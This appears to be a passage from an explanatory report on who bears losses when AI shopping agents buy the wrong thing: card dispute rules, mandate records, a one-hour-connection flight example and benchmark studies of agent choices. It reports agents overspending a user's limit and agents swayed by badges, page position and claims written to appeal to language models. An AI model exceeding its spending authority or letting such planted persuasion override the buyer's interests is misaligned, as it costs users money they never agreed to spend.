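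The rules are clearest for non-delivery, because that problem existed long before agents, and least clear when the agent itself made the mistake. No card network, bank or court appears to have published a count of agent disputes or a decision in one. Banks may have settled some cases privately, but outsiders cannot learn from the results.

The type of card matters most when the agent exceeds its spending limit. A debit card user probably bears the full 480 dollars, including the 80 she never allowed, while a credit card user can still argue that the agent lacked authority. In Europe, the 14-day right to withdraw would solve most of the camera problems under any of these schemes, but not the travel problems.

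### The flight with a one-hour connection

Goodwin's flight is the hardest case, because the bank and the airline can both show that they did their jobs. Suppose the user asks for a flight from Lisbon to Denver on Friday, with no more than one stop, for under $500. The agent, acting alone, books a non-refundable $480 ticket through Newark, where the user has one hour to clear customs, collect her suitcase and check it in again.

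The buyer could first claim that she never authorised this payment. Her best argument, according to Goodwin, is that any request for a ticket implies one the traveller can use. A competent human travel agent would have understood that. On a debit card the argument will probably fail at once, since Regulation E makes her responsible even when her agent exceeds her instructions.

A credit card issuer has to prove that the agent had authority, but it can cite the cardholder's instruction to buy exactly this kind of ticket. Even if that instruction excluded unusable tickets, the issuer could argue apparent authority, because the airline had no reason to doubt the order. Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility makes her claim even harder, while Mastercard's public rules have no equivalent.

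She could instead complain that the flight was not as described, but the airline described two flights with their departure times and is ready to operate both. It never promised that an hour would be enough for her.

American Express would compare the ticket with the instruction she approved. The route, the date, the number of stops and the price all match, so her claim would probably fail. If she had asked for "a comfortable connection", the company could still refuse the claim because the instruction was subjective.

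At an OpenAI checkout, much would depend on the approval screen. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes the user reviewing the items, the total and the chosen card. If the screen listed both flights with their times, she could have noticed the short connection, so her approval is strong evidence against her. If it showed only "Lisbon to Denver, 480 dollars", she could argue that she never approved the connection. Under the wallet's terms, as Chargeflow summarises them, her approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details she saw before checkout. OpenAI may share its records, but it doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it to.

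If she paid through x402, she would have nobody to file a dispute with. Under every scheme, she could still ask the airline for whatever refund the fare allows, or bring a claim against the agent provider. Goodwin's lawyers expect claims like hers against providers, because nobody can anticipate every situation and an agent may fill the gaps in ways no sensible person would.

The lawyers also say this leaves providers two options: treat a purchase as authorised once it meets the most important conditions, or make the user review the seller's terms before each purchase. The second is safer but makes the product less attractive. Asking her seems clearly better for a non-refundable flight, because a few seconds checking the itinerary could have saved her 480 dollars, but asking her about toilet paper would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

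### How the same record can hurt or help her

In the first case, nobody kept a record of the traveller's instructions. She tells her issuer that the agent misunderstood her, and the airline can prove only that it sold a ticket. If Suresh is right that such a dispute is equally likely to go either way, her claim is worth 240 dollars on average.

Now suppose the airline can produce a signed mandate listing the route, date, number of stops and price ceiling, and the ticket meets every term. Her issuer has little reason to file the dispute, and the airline has a good answer if it does. Her chances are now much worse, although she is telling the truth in both cases and the ticket is equally useless.

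This is partly fair, because the airline did nothing wrong and a dishonest customer would have profited from the same lack of evidence. But a busy dispute clerk could easily take a perfect match as proof that she got what she wanted. A long list of conditions might even count against her, because if she specified the seat, the meal and the airline, her opponent can ask why she didn't mention the connection.

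The same kind of signed record would have the opposite effect if she had also recorded a minimum connection of two hours and the agent had still booked the one-hour connection. The record would then be her best evidence, because one hour is plainly less than two. Her claim should fit American Express's promise, she would have a much better argument against a credit card issuer, and a Visa agent would have broken the network's rule on staying within the user's criteria. She might still lose on a debit card, or against an airline that never saw the two-hour limit. But her case against the agent provider would no longer depend on what a sensible traveller would have assumed.

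Such a limit may be hard to record, because connection times are not among AP2's standard limits or the limits that software enforces under Verifiable Intent. A user can therefore most easily prove the breaches that software is best at preventing.

### How agents choose when the instructions run out

If agents mostly obey explicit instructions, their remaining mistakes will tend to be errors within limits. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested both how well agents follow instructions and how they choose within limits, using a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They first told the agents to choose a certain brand or colour, or to stay within a budget. The newest models in the test, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, almost never failed.

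The researchers then gave no such instruction and made one product slightly better than otherwise identical alternatives. When that product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude 4 still chose a lower-rated one in 28.7% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%.

A further experiment randomized positions, badges, prices and ratings in 500 arrangements for each type of product. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the probability to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second or third place in the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it. Telling the agents to ignore position only slightly reduced its effect. A mandate that limited only the price and the shop would have permitted all of these choices.

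People are also swayed this way, though apparently less than agents. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between two products in more than 80,000 trials, and asked 30 people to make 50 choices each from the same pairs. They added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to some product pages, which shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points. Price differences shifted them by 9.4. The largest effects on agents exceeded 90 points. The gap may be partly an artefact, because many of the models ran at a setting that makes their answers very consistent, so a slight preference could produce a large shift.

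These experiments used models from 2025, but newer agents show a similar pattern. *EComAgentBench* (2026), a set of 662 shopping tasks, separates the requirements the user states from those the agent must find out. In its tests, GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the stated requirements, but only 69.8% of those it had to infer from a description of the user and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. In another benchmark, *Beyond expert users* (2026), all the models scored highly when they had the user's full preferences, but all did worse when they had to learn them through conversation.

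*Agentic Commerce World* (2026) describes a purchase in a simulated marketplace that closely resembles a real dispute. The buyer wanted a product for no more than 140 dollars with at least 12 months of warranty, and told the agent to prioritize quality among the products that qualified. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, found one for 91 dollars with a quality score of 82 and another for 108 dollars with a score of 96, both with a 24-month warranty. It bought the cheaper one, and the marketplace accepted the order because it met the price and warranty limits. Checking the order against a mandate that recorded only those limits would not reveal the mistake; the mandate would also need to record the buyer's preference for quality.

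These figures don't predict how many purchases users will dispute. Few people would notice that their agent had missed a rating 0.1 stars higher, and even fewer would call their bank about it. But the experiments suggest that agents will still make many bad choices even with tighter limits and better signatures.

### Passing the loss to the agent provider

Goodwin's lawyers expect that a user with no suitable ground for dispute may describe her complaint so that it fits one. In the camera example, the shop's page clearly stated that the price didn't include a lens, but the user tells her issuer that the camera was "not as described". She may believe this, because the agent's summary may not have mentioned that the lens was excluded. The issuer has seen neither the summary nor the shop's page, so it may well file the dispute.

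Chargeflow therefore says the merchant bears the loss in such disputes by default, unless the merchant shows that the order matched both the mandate and the listing. The user should usually lose on the evidence, but a merchant that never responds or has no mandate to show may still lose the 480 dollars.

A merchant's bargaining power determines whether it can pass this loss to the agent provider. Suppose an electronics chain and a local camera shop each lose ten such disputes, or 4,800 dollars. The chain bills the provider under its contract. The shop has probably accepted the provider's standard terms, which may favour the provider, as OpenAI's merchant terms do. It would then bear most or all of the loss for the same mistakes. Providers may also first fix the mistakes that cost their largest partners money.

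Insurance may not help the small shop much. Some fraud-screening companies guarantee to repay chargebacks on orders they approved. Chargeflow warns that these guarantees often cover only fraud, while many agent disputes are filed as complaints about the goods. A repaid chargeback also still counts towards the merchant's dispute ratio.

A cheaper protection is to give the user a chance to stop the order. Chargeflow suggests that shops send a confirmation with a cancellation link as soon as an agent buys something, then wait before shipping. A user who reads "camera body, lens not included" on her phone could then cancel before anyone loses money. This works less well for concert tickets or the last seats on a flight, which the seller may not be able to sell again.

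Payment processors could also help shops by tracking each agent's record. Suresh proposes a reputation score for each agent, based on figures such as its average order, return rate and chargeback rate. A processor such as Worldpay handles payments for many shops, so it could spot a faulty agent that no single shop would notice. A shop could then ask for human confirmation when an agent with a poor record places a large order.

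Banks also have reasonable worries, since an issuer may have to absorb a fraud loss or judge instructions it has never seen. Goodwin notes that banks can limit their exposure by restricting or banning the use of their cards with agents. Customers who want to use an agent would then have fewer ways to pay that carry any dispute rights.

### What companies and consumer advocates want

The companies behind these schemes argue that signed records and familiar dispute rules can protect everyone. Visa says that its European agent purchases are linked to a verified user and her explicit instruction, and that this keeps her "fully in control". Jalpesh Chitalia, who leads growth products at Visa, made a similar case at an event held by Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. He wants the network to record the user's mandate and the agent's actions, so that a dispute can be decided by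 what she explicitly approved. He also stressed that rules must hold the parties accountable.

This approach should work well against thieves, false claims and shops that don't deliver. It also addresses a common fear about agent purchases. In a Worldpay survey that Suresh cites, 95% of consumers had at least one concern about them, and half said fraud protection would increase their trust. Users of ChatGPT Wallet keep their cards' protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

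Relying on what the user explicitly approved is a weakness. The traveller approved every term in her mandate, but none of them covered the problem she had. Approving each purchase reduces this risk, but OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate whole purchases within limits on spending, category or time. Purchases through its checkout could then also exceed those limits, or be wrong while staying within them.

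Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* raises a different concern, whether the agent works for the user at all. Ginny Fahs, the organisation's director of product research and development, pointed to studies in which a product's place on the page, or claims written to appeal to language models, swayed agents' choices. She wants those choices to reflect what buyers care about, such as affordability, sustainability and ethical labour. Dazza Greenwood of Stanford named a duty of loyalty as one of three foundations for agent purchases, along with authorisation and evaluation. Companies can already log a user's consent, but nobody has formally defined or measured loyalty.

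The consumer groups' proposals are mostly aims. Consumer Reports calls for standards built on trust, transparency and accountability, and planned further sessions on measuring loyalty and on liability for agents' mistakes. In its account of the event, it doesn't demand a particular refund right or name the company that should pay. The National Consumer Law Center is more specific. It asks Congress to reject safe harbours and a federal override of state law, but this would only preserve existing rights and wouldn't create one for errors an agent makes within the user's limits.

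A duty of loyalty would help a user whose agent chose a camera because the shop paid a commission. It would do much less for the traveller, since a loyal agent can still fail to account for customs. She would need the provider to owe her a duty of care, or someone to cover the agent's mistakes regardless of fault. American Express's promise comes closest to this no-fault cover, but it probably applies only when the agent fails to follow the instructions she recorded.

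Merchants' representatives mainly ask for better evidence and a fairer split of the losses. Suresh wants liability rules under which no single party carries an undue burden, and is working to give merchants records of shoppers' instructions. According to The Paypers, Chargebacks911, a company that handles disputes for merchants and banks, recommends documenting the agent's permissions when the user grants them, logging its behaviour throughout the purchase, and adjusting fraud filters to account for agents. The company sells software for this, but the advice is sound. A full log could also help users if it includes their original request and they can get a copy. The recommendations, addressed to merchants, acquirers and financial institutions, don't include giving users a copy.
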